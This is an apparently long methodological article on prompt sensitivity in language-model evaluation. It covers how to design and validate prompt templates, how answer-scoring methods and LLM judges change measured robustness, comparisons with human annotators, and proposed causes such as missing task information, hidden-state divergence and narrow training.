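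Annotators checked whether each of 4,452 paraphrases made only the requested change, kept the meaning, and sounded like something a person would write. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 for one generating model and 0.92 for the other on prepositions, but only 0.23 and 0.16 on synonyms. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

An automatic filter then replaced the annotators. They had judged 93% of the formal-style paraphrases it accepted to be valid, but only 43% of those that changed the voice. This weakens one of the study's most striking results, a fall of nearly 12% in Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra after a change of voice, because some of those questions may have changed in meaning.

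Averaging over different kinds of wording can hide opposite effects, which is a good reason to keep them separate. In the same study, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, fell by only 0.12% on average over the controlled paraphrases, but it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms.

### Twelve templates for four techniques

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare the four techniques on physics questions like the average-speed item, and three people each write one template per technique. That makes twelve templates, the same number *ProSA* (2024) used for each of its datasets with objective answers.

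The evaluator writes the parts that must stay the same: the slot for the item, and a closing instruction to end with a line that reads "Answer:" followed by a letter. The brief defines each technique and fixes the persona. It contains no sample wording, which could pull the writers toward one phrasing, and the writers don't see each other's work. Their templates might look like this, with each numbered rule on its own line:

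| Technique | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answer the question below. Give no explanation. | Choose the correct option. Write only the answer line. | Decide which option is right. Leave out your working. |
| Chain-of-thought | Answer the question below. Reason step by step first. | Choose the correct option. Write out your reasoning before the answer line. | Decide which option is right. Show your working. |
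| Role-play | You are an experienced physics teacher. Answer the question below. Give no explanation. | Act as an experienced physics teacher. Choose the correct option. Write only the answer line. | Imagine that you are an experienced physics teacher. Decide which option is right. Leave out your working. |
| List | 1. Answer the question below. 2. Give no explanation. | 1. Choose the correct option. 2. Write only the answer line. | 1. Decide which option is right. 2. Leave out your working. |

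The role-play and list templates reuse each writer's direct wording, which isolates the effects of the persona and the layout.

If three people each write one template for each of the four techniques, a writer's habits affect every technique. With twelve people writing one template each, a technique might score higher simply because its three writers were better at writing instructions. It also helps to choose three people with different backgrounds, such as a researcher, a physics teacher and someone who uses a chatbot at work.

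Before running the evaluation, the evaluator checks that each item has the same correct answer under every template. A seemingly harmless rewording of writer 3's template, "Which option would most people choose?", could change the correct answer to the average-speed item from B to C, because C is the common mistake. The evaluator then checks that no template has lost information. If "Give no explanation" were missing from writer 1's role-play template, the evaluator would need to restore it.

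A second reader should then sort the templates into the four groups without knowing which technique each one is meant to use. This check catches the problem in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, where prompts for the same task differed in role and output. With only twelve templates, the evaluator can resolve every disagreement and rewrite the template, rather than just report an agreement statistic.

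Researchers remove near-duplicates last. If writers 1 and 2 had both written "Answer the question below. Give no explanation", the direct technique would have two wordings instead of three, and one of them would count twice. Word overlap is more useful for finding these cases than a measure of similar meaning, which can't distinguish them because all wordings of a technique should mean the same thing. Near-duplicates can still score differently, however. In one template from Mizrahi and colleagues, changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81%.

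Once the templates pass, the evaluator fixes the set and keeps it whatever the scores turn out to be, as Webson and Pavlick did.

### Why one template per technique is not enough

A template's score depends partly on its technique and partly on its wording. Leaving sampling noise aside,

score = m + T + W,

where m is the average over all templates, T is the effect of the technique, and W is the effect of this particular wording. With one chain-of-thought template and one direct template, the difference between the scores is

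D = (T for chain-of-thought − T for direct) + (W for chain-of-thought − W for direct).

The evaluator observes D but can't tell how much of it comes from each bracketed term. Testing more items reduces the noise in D but doesn't remove the effects of the two wordings, because the same two apply to every item. The evaluator can learn how large W tends to be only by testing more wordings.

Here are invented scores for the twelve templates:

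| Technique | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 70% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Chain-of-thought | 78% | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Role-play | 69% | 75% | 72% | 72% |
| List | 77% | 74% | 71% | 74% |

A study that used only writer 1's templates would report that chain-of-thought adds 8 points, while one that used only writer 2's would report a loss of 1 point. Pairing any chain-of-thought template with any direct one gives nine possible results, from −1 to +11, and a researcher who has only one of these results can't tell where it falls in that range.

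Across the full set, chain-of-thought gives an average gain of 5 points. Within each technique, the three scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the standard error of a difference between two averages is 3 × √(2/3), or about 2.4 points. If the three wordings are a fair sample of the possible ones, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.6 to 10.6. Chain-of-thought probably helps here, but the interval includes zero, so the result is not conclusive. The 1-point gap between list and direct is too small to interpret.

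Rewording a prompt can change how closely a model's labels agree with human labels. In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), researchers had a model judge whether documents matched a search, then paraphrased their best prompt 42 times without changing its design. Agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, had a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.71. Some of that variation came from the choice of documents.

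Do, Dinh and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, made an even smaller change by adding "Please" to a chain-of-thought prompt, which left the technique the same. Across three models and four tests, the changes in score ranged from −9.5 to +7.5 points. Some of this could be chance, since all the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test. By comparison, Lu and colleagues found that chain-of-thought raised accuracy by 1.8 points, in a study with only one or two prompts per technique.

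Averaging over more wordings can't remove a difference that all the templates for a technique share. In a meta-analysis of more than 150 papers and blog posts, Do and colleagues identified 21 properties of prompts, such as politeness and clear objectives. They had GPT-4o rate 969 prompts on each property and found strong correlations in 17 of the 210 possible pairs of properties. Prompts that did more to break a task into steps also tended to state their objectives more clearly, with a correlation of 0.87. If writers unintentionally make their chain-of-thought templates clearer than their direct ones, the measured effect of the technique will include the effect of that clarity, however many writers contribute.

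## How scoring affects measured sensitivity

When a reworded template lowers a score, the model may have given worse answers, or the scorer may have failed to recognise answers that were as good as before. A published score doesn't show which happened, because it counts only the answers the scorer accepted.

### Three ways to read an answer

The first method is the original MMLU procedure, which takes the most probable option letter as the model's choice. *Mind the Gap* (2025) lists it among the most common methods. It takes little compute and always produces an answer, but it assumes that the model was about to write an option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. A model might start with "I believe the answer is A", so its first token isn't an option letter, or with "A possible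 answer could be C", where the first token looks like an option but is an article. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more stable than first-token choices when the researchers altered the prompts, especially in models where the two often disagreed.

A second method searches the written reply for a fixed pattern, and evaluators often try several patterns in order. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses five, including "the answer is" followed by a letter, and a letter and bracket alone at the end of a line. It then has GPT-4o-mini extract the letter too, and uses the pattern's result only if GPT-4o-mini returns nothing.

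In the third method, an LLM judge receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and checks whether the reply matches the reference. The judge can accept an answer in any phrasing, but it can make mistakes, and its verdict depends on its own prompt.

### One answer in three phrasings

Here are three correct replies to the average-speed item, where option B is 80 km/h. The strict pattern matches only the words "answer is" followed by a letter, with or without brackets.

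| Reply | Strict pattern | Letter probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is (B). | Correct | Uncertain, because the reply starts with "The" | Correct |
| B, since 240 km in 3 hours is 80 km/h. | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| The car averages 80 km/h. | Wrong | Uncertain, because the reply starts with "The" | Correct |

Looser patterns cause different errors. *ABCD* (2026) describes the fallback in the standard MMLU-Pro software, which takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. That would find the B in the second reply. But if a model wrote "B, I think", the software would record the word "I" as the answer, because I is one of MMLU-Pro's ten options.

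Suppose a model answers a share c of the questions correctly under every template, and the pattern can read a share m of its replies under template T. If readable replies are no more likely to be correct than the others, and the scorer marks unreadable ones wrong, then

measured accuracy(T) = c × m(T).

If c is 80%, a template that yields 95% readable replies scores 76%, and one that yields 75% readable replies scores 60%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from phrasing. These rates are realistic. In *ABCD*, the first pattern worked on over 95% of outputs from most models, but on only about 70% to 80% of outputs from two DeepSeek models.

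Changing the prompt technique without changing the scorer can have a large effect on measured accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and took the first character of each reply as the answer. Average accuracy was 79.6% over four ordinary templates and 14.2% with a chain-of-thought template. With that template, all five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing because their replies often began with words such as "Let" or "First" instead of the answer.

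The researchers then rescored the same chain-of-thought replies in two ways. Searching for phrases such as "Final answer:" raised the average to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and making the model choose a letter instead raised it to 80.8%. The difference between the two methods came mostly from Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated itself until it reached the token limit and so never wrote a final answer.

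First-character scoring might also explain why DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model trained to reason, had a 57-point spread on ARC-Challenge even without the chain-of-thought template, the largest of the ten models the researchers compared. A model that tends to reason before answering may be marked wrong by a scorer that reads only the first character, even when its final answer is correct. The researchers didn't rescore those replies, so this remains a guess.

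### Twelve templates, scored two ways

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research came from scoring. It tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all with greedy decoding. Each benchmark had twelve templates, which GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the original prompts.

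The heuristic scoring differed by benchmark. For the multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), it compared the probabilities of the options. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it measured word overlap with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" scored only half against "50 years". For MATH, software extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, had no heuristic scorer. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the answers on all six benchmarks.

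The clearest contrast was Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. Its heuristic accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, it averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which must be a misprint, since twelve scores with that standard deviation can be at most about 2 points apart.)

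To compare rankings, Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated Spearman's correlation for every pair of templates. With K models and d as the change in a model's rank,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (K(K² − 1)).

Identical rankings give 1. With four models, a swap between two neighbours gives 0.8. The table shows the averages over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Heuristic scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
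|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | None available | None available | 0.81 |

The heuristic results for the three multiple-choice tests cover only the four open-weight models, so the second column is the fair comparison. Using the judge made the rankings more stable on all three tests, but the GPQA rankings still changed a good deal. Including the commercial models raises the correlation to 0.90, probably because they are easy to tell apart from the smaller models.

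Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of scoring and that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. Results from older models support the first conclusion. For Llama-2-7B, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the stability doesn't depend on recent improvements in models.

Results on MATH show that a rule-based scorer can be as stable as a judge if it recognises equivalent answers. MATH is a fairly easy test of stability, though, because its templates differ mainly in labels such as "Problem" and "Task" and in their solved examples.

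Probability scoring can also be the more stable method. In tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B's scores varied far less between formats with probability scoring than with scoring based on generated text. The two results are compatible if probabilities work well when a template leads straight to the label. Five of Hua's twelve multiple-choice templates ask for a phrase before the label, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". After such an instruction, the model's most likely first word is "I", and the probabilities of the option labels at that point reveal little about its choice.

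### The human check and what averages hide

Hua and colleagues had three students check the judge's marking. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Each student marked all 3,600 answers across the benchmarks. Cohen's kappa between the students' majority verdict and the judge's was 0.92 overall. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also agreed least with one another. This is good evidence that the judge marked answers much as people would.

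The same marks show that the result changed with the template for 27% of the questions, and for 48% of those in GPQA. Hua and colleagues present the 73% of questions for which all twelve answers received the same verdict as evidence that templates have minimal impact. A few of the changes could be marking errors, but the students agreed closely on the multiple-choice tests.

Average accuracy can stay almost constant while individual results change. If a model gets questions 1 to 10 wrong under one template and questions 11 to 20 wrong under another, it scores 90 out of 100 both times, although 20 results have changed. Hua's standard deviations and rankings depend on averages, so they don't reflect changes that cancel out.

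In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured such changes directly. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and tested 13 models with deterministic decoding. For factual questions, they labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and accepted a label only if at least three of four LLM judges agreed. For mathematics, they treated equivalent numbers as the same. The study varied the question and not the template, so it tests a related but different claim from Hua's.

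| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with more than one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 55.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.9% | 47.2% |

The last column should be read with caution because Qwen3-1.7B gets about 1% of SimpleQA questions right, so nearly all of its changes must be between a wrong answer and no attempt. The wording affects whether the model attempts an answer, but rarely whether the answer is correct.

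Faulty paraphrases may explain much of the GSM8K figure. Human annotators and the filter agreed on 92.4% of the pairs they checked. If the other 7.6% were faulty, and each question had the study's average of 8.4 paraphrases, about half the questions would include at least one faulty paraphrase. That would also explain why GPT-4.1's average fell by 4.3 points while its majority answer stayed correct on 93.6% of questions. On TruthfulQA, agreement was 98%. On the same assumption, only about 15% of questions with eight paraphrases would include a faulty one, so faulty paraphrases are less likely to explain GPT-4o's 28%.

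Newer models appear less sensitive to rewording. On the counting problems in *CombEval* (2026), the share that GPT-5.5 solved in both of two equivalent wordings was only 0.76% below the share it solved in the original wording. The drop was larger for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 decision problems and found no statistically reliable change in four models' overall behaviour, though this result is also an average.

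The source of the paraphrases could also make models look robust. In Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by at most 0.4 points on average, compared with 6.5 points for typos and other changes to individual words. The researchers suggest that a model's paraphrases may standardise the language and so make questions easier. GPT-4o also wrote Hua's templates. (GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, did lose 5.7 points to paraphrasing, so the effect isn't always small.)

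Rigid scoring can create large differences between prompt templates, so a study that uses it can't attribute those differences to the model without rescoring the replies. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, acknowledge this limitation in their own personality tests of 13 open-weight models. They read the answers from token probabilities and leave open whether another method would show the same effects.

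We do not yet know how often a current model changes its answer when a person rewords the template. Measuring this would require templates written by people, scoring by meaning, a count of changed results for each question, and repeated runs of the same prompt for comparison. Hua's result also covers only wording and layout. None of the multiple-choice templates assigns a persona or asks for written reasoning, so the result provides no evidence that differences between techniques are artefacts.

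### The judge's prompt is also a template

Hua and colleagues tried a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge and got almost the same scores. They didn't report rewording the judge's prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that a judge with a fully reworded prompt is in effect a new measuring instrument, and that researchers should check it separately.

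*PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs* (Leiter and Eger, 2024) is the largest comparison of judge prompts. Seven open-weight models rated translations and summaries without a reference answer, using 720 templates that combined three basic prompts, 24 task descriptions and ten output formats. One basic prompt asked for a rating directly, another asked for step-by-step reasoning first, and the third also asked the model to describe its emotions. The formats included numerical scales and labels such as "catastrophic", "indifferent" and "marvelous". The study measured each template's performance by how well its ratings correlated with human ratings.

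No template suited every model. Verbal labels appeared in 90.2% of the best templates for Llama3-70B, compared with 8% for Orca-13B. Prompts with step-by-step reasoning made up 86.2% of the best templates for Tower-13B and less than 10% for four other models. Changing the scale from "0 to 100" to "−100 to 100" barely affected how the models ranked as judges, but changing from simple to complex verbal labels strongly affected the ranking. A format's median performance across variations in the rest of the template was the most stable predictor of its performance in a new setting.

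The study has a scoring problem of its own. Replies were limited to 180 tokens, and software took the last number or label in each as the rating. In the first phase, it found no rating in 12.7% of replies and used the template's average rating instead. A judge that reasons at length could run out of tokens before giving a rating, so the limit may explain part of chain-of-thought's poor results.

Checking an answer against a reference is easier than rating a summary, and the results in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* are consistent with that. The researchers gave five judge models reworded prompts and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of verdicts. Five runs with an unchanged prompt gave 0.89. Across rewordings, the average was 0.40 in the paper's detailed results, although its text gives 0.24. Kappa across rewordings was 0.69 for judging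 whether an answer followed from the evidence, 0.47 for correctness and 0.28 for the quality of open-ended responses. On correctness, individual models ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, so even a judge with a reference answer needs to be checked for consistency.

### The same changes for human annotators

Ten people who received the same rewordings in the *Prompt Lottery* study reached a kappa of 0.80, so those judge models were much less consistent than people. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) made a broader comparison that included some changes well beyond rewording. People and five open-weight models rated how offensive texts were and identified the emotions in them. Each task had a base instruction and nine variants, with changes such as reordered, misspelled or new labels, added definitions, or a request for confidence.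 Ten people answered each combination of text and instruction, and each person saw only one variant per task. The models answered each combination 100 times.

Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they differ, measured how far the answers under each variant differed from those under the base instruction. The average divergence was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), but it varied less across variants for people, with a standard deviation of 0.03 compared with 0.14 for models.

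Most of the higher human average is probably sampling noise, so it doesn't show that people are more sensitive than the models. Two groups of ten people will give somewhat different answers even to the same instruction. Small changes to a conjunction, such as adding "or" to the list of labels, gave a divergence of 0.31 or 0.32 for people and at most 0.10 for the models. Li and colleagues also attribute the higher human average to the small samples. The narrow spread is more informative because it suggests that most variants had little further effect on people.

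Changing the labels affected both people and models. Replacing the emotion labels with synonyms produced a divergence of 0.44 for people and between 0.35 and 0.48 for the models. People's answers changed by a statistically significant amount for five of the nine variants on offensiveness and three of the nine on emotion.

Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed label order affect people less than models. Their tests only partly support this, because reversed order significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings and misspelled labels changed their emotion ratings. The tests also treat every answer as independent, although each person rated 20 texts under one instruction. A few unusually lenient raters in one group could therefore create a difference that looks like an effect of the instruction.

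People's verdicts change when the labels or scale change, so an evaluator shouldn't expect a judge model's verdicts to stay identical. A fairer test keeps the labels and scale fixed and changes only the wording around them. If the evaluator has saved the tested model's replies, the judge can score the same replies under several prompts, and any difference in the results must come from the judging.

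## Why models answer equivalent templates differently

Rigid scoring explains only part of prompt sensitivity, since rewording the prompt still changed some results when Faghih and colleagues scored answers by meaning. Researchers have looked for causes in the template, the model's internal processing and its training.

Some background on that processing is useful here. Each layer of a model gives every token in the prompt a new list of numbers, called its hidden state. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

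P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / the sum of exp(zⱼ) over every token j.

If a template raises the logits of all four option letters by the same amount, the letters become more probable, but their ranking stays the same.

### Missing information

In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies measured sensitivity with templates that barely describe the task. They compared ten minimal prompts, which give no instruction, with ten instruction prompts, which state the task and the permitted labels. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three LLaMA models on film review classification (SST2), news story classification (AG News) and MMLU.

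The table shows results for the base LLaMA-3.1-8B, with the most probable label taken as the answer. Standard deviations across prompts are in brackets. The paper calls its label scores logits, but they are softmax probabilities.

| Task | Accuracy, minimal | Accuracy, instruction | Probability of all labels together, minimal | Probability of all labels together, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
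| SST2 | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) | 2.5% | 52.6% |
| MMLU | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| AG News | Between 66% and 75% | 62.9% (5.0) | 0.06% | 32.5% |

The first two rows support the argument. With a minimal prompt, the model assigns most of its probability to text other than a label, such as more text about the film, and its accuracy depends heavily on the wording. On MMLU, accuracy averaged 52.7% for the minimal prompts with above-average label probabilities and 22.4% for the others, slightly worse than guessing.

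On AG News, the minimal prompts scored far above the 25% expected from guessing and also beat the instruction prompts. This counts against Pecher and colleagues' suggestion that choices based on tiny label probabilities are close to random. The correct label can have a very low probability and still be more probable than the other labels.

To find out where the effect arises, Pecher and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts the correct label from weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state. In the middle layers, the probes did well with both kinds of prompt, usually only slightly better with instruction prompts. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and fell to about chance in the last layers. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the model can work out the answer under either kind of prompt, and that missing information mainly affects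 the final layers, where the model prepares its output.

The middle-layer results are good evidence that the information is present, although a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The fall in the last layers is harder to interpret, because a result near chance there may mean that the probe fitted badly. Apart from a rescaling, the model's choice between labels also comes from weighted sums of the final hidden state, so a well-fitted probe should do at least as well there as the model, which scored 85% on SST2 with instruction prompts.

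Solved examples were the most consistent remedy. With two examples per label, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1's average MMLU score on the minimal prompts rose from 51.2% to 66.7%, and the standard deviation fell from 20.7 points to 2.4. The examples supply much of the missing information by showing the labels and the format.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in longer responses. The researchers had one model rewrite 12,000 instructions in ten ways each, another respond to all 132,000 versions, and a third score the responses. Instructions with high and stable scores more often contained technical terms and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". Such wording might just be more common in easier tasks, so the researchers also built a tool that adds it to prompts. The tool reduced the variance of code generation scores by 40.7%.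 However, it also adds requests for step-by-step derivations and bullet points, so some of the improvement may come from a change in prompting technique.

### The mathematics of small input changes

Two templates can produce different answers even when neither is missing information. To study why, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function and ask how much its output can change when its input changes slightly.

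Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let Δh be the difference between them. The output is the log-probability of the correct answer token, y. The gradient g says how quickly that output changes as each number in h₀ changes. For a small Δh, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so

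|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖.

For example, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the hidden states are 20 apart, the log-probability can change by at most about 1, which would multiply or divide the probability by 2.7. If the difference between the hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, the log-probability does not change.

Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the upper bound rose. An image classifier, by contrast, moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

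The distances in this comparison aren't directly comparable because the image classifier's vectors were first scaled to length 1, which limits any distance between them to 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, so part of the growth could come from hidden states getting longer in later layers. The Taylor approximation also holds only for small differences, and 70 may be too large for it. Even if the approximation holds, a high upper bound allows a large change in the output without showing that one occurs.

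Researchers got more direct evidence by replacing one prompt's hidden state with the equivalent prompt's at a chosen layer, then letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three-quarters. The drop to 0.73 reduces the difference in probability from a factor of about 12 to a factor of about 2. The difference between the hidden states therefore causes much of the difference in output, although the experiment doesn't explain why the states diverge.

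Typos moved the hidden states furthest in most tests, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This fits Romanou and colleagues' finding that typos lowered accuracy more than paraphrases written by a model did.

Liu and Chu also report that the template affected the correct answer's logit more than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. They ran 12 templates on 500 questions from each dataset and measured how much of the variation in that logit came from the template and how much from the question.

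A template that raises the logits of A, B, C and D equally adds to the template's share without changing any answer, so this result doesn't mean that the template influences the model's choice more than the question does. The 12 templates also differ in how clearly they ask for a letter. Four end with "Answer:", three end with an instruction to reply with a letter, and five end with the last option and no cue. After those five, the model may be about to write a line break or a sentence, which would lower the logits of all the letters. Some of this result may therefore be another effect of missing information.

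### Changed relations between words

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how a template changes the way words in an item combine. One example is "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word alone suggests that meaning, so the two together have an effect beyond their separate effects. The researchers call this additional effect an interaction.

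To calculate it, they mask words and record v, the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. For two words,

I = v(both words) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

If the four values were 2.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the interaction would be 1.7. For a larger set of words S, the calculation adds and subtracts v over every subset S′:

I(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × v(S′).

Added together, the interactions reproduce the model's score exactly, and a small share of them accounts for most of it. The sensitivity measure, IPS, uses only interactions that are strong under at least one of two templates, T and U. After rescaling them, it takes the average of

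|I(T) − I(U)| / ((|I(T)| + |I(U)|) / 2)

over interactions, questions and pairs of templates. The value is 0 for an interaction that stays the same and 2 for one that changes sign.

In one case, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched a model from the right answer to a wrong one on a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.624 to 0.608, a difference of 0.03 when divided by the average magnitude of the two scores. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.518 to −0.059, a difference of 2 by the same measure. The model no longer combined the negation with the correct option, "dogs", in the same way.

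Output matching records only whether the final answer changed. IPS can also detect when some interactions get stronger and others weaker but the total still favours the same answer. Qin and colleagues found that most strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, meaning that they changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Models with higher IPS also tended to give less consistent answers. That correlation is across models, so it doesn't show that unstable interactions on a particular question make its answer more likely to change.

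Across 50 open models, IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These values are high for templates that differ only in details such as capitals and separators. A model would score 1.268 if every interaction shrank to about 22% of its former strength. The scores are high partly because any change of sign counts as 2 in the formula, even a change from 0.11 to −0.01.

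IPS was lower in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and when the prompt included solved examples, the first of which usually helped most. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in the template may send the same words to different parts of such a model. They calculate every interaction from outputs on masked prompts. The measure therefore describes in finer detail how the output depends on the words, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model, although they describe interactions as the model's internal logic.

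### Training on more than one template

A model may be sensitive to wording because it learned a task together with the wording used to teach it. Sun and colleagues found that models do better with instructions seen in training, which is consistent with this explanation. *Adam's Law* (2026) proposes more broadly that models perform better with more common wordings, but describes the link to task performance as a hypothesis.

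If narrow training is the cause, training on varied templates should help. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) tested this by training four base models on 48 datasets and evaluating them on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. One method used a single template per dataset. Three others used every template but differed in how they grouped examples into batches, the sets of examples used for each update to the model's weights.

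The last two methods add a goal to training. PPCL penalises differences between the model's output probabilities under equivalent prompts. CoIN makes the model's hidden states more similar for equivalent prompts and less similar for different ones. The table shows Rouge-L scores for two of the models. Rouge-L measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Llama3.2-1B: worst, average, best template | Llama3.1-8B: worst, average, best template |
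|---|---|---|
| Single template per dataset | 0.210, 0.479, 0.629 | 0.519, 0.639, 0.730 |
| All templates, shuffled | 0.310, 0.531, 0.623 | 0.458, 0.642, 0.721 |
| All templates for an example in one batch | 0.379, 0.524, 0.608 | 0.464, 0.648, 0.726 |
| One template per batch | 0.363, 0.534, 0.634 | 0.493, 0.645, 0.723 |
| PPCL | 0.316, 0.531, 0.639 | 0.470, 0.649, 0.741 |
| CoIN | 0.302, 0.511, 0.613 | 0.530, 0.643, 0.720 |

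Using one template per batch was the most reliable method. It greatly improved the worst template's score in both small models without lowering the best. Putting all of an example's templates in one batch also narrowed the gap between the best and worst scores in Llama3.2-1B, but partly by lowering the best. In Llama3.1-8B, however, most of the multi-template methods led to a lower worst score than single-template training did.

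The batches probably differed because averaging the templates' updates in one batch cancels part of each update. When the researchers calculated each template's update separately, the direction of change differed between templates for 57% to 64% of the trainable parameters. These differences were greatest in the earliest layers, which fits the idea that those layers depend most on the surface form of the prompt.

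PPCL and CoIN rarely beat the simpler methods. CoIN made hidden states more similar at the answer tokens, where its training objective was applied, but had little or no advantage at the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write. PPCL made the two Llama models' outputs more consistent on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

The gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance, depending on the method. Averaged over the four models, it was about 56% of the average score with single-template training and 42% with one template per batch. Training on a single template therefore seems to explain some of the sensitivity, but most of it remains when the training templates vary.

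The remaining gap looks larger on Rouge-L than on a test of choosing between answers, because Rouge-L scores the text the model writes, and some templates for the same dataset expect different answer words. When Sadrieh and Štefánik checked whether the model ranked the correct answer highest, the gap for Qwen3-8B with one template per batch was about 7 points, compared with 30 on Rouge-L.

### From a new wording to a new technique

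These explanations are based mostly on comparisons of templates that ask for the same kind of output, and some apply better than others when the technique changes. Missing information is relevant when a persona or a list also gives the model information about the task, as in the role of an expert in the area of a circle. It can't explain the difference in results between the direct and chain-of-thought templates for the average-speed item, because both state the task, the options and the form of the answer.

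Liu and Chu's method and IPS both measure how likely the correct answer is to be the next token. Under a chain-of-thought template, the next token should start the reasoning, so a large drop in the answer letter's probability means the model is following the instruction. Training for consistency has a similar limit, because a model trained to give identical outputs under direct and chain-of-thought templates would learn to ignore one of the requests. Sadrieh and Štefánik removed templates that changed the type of task.

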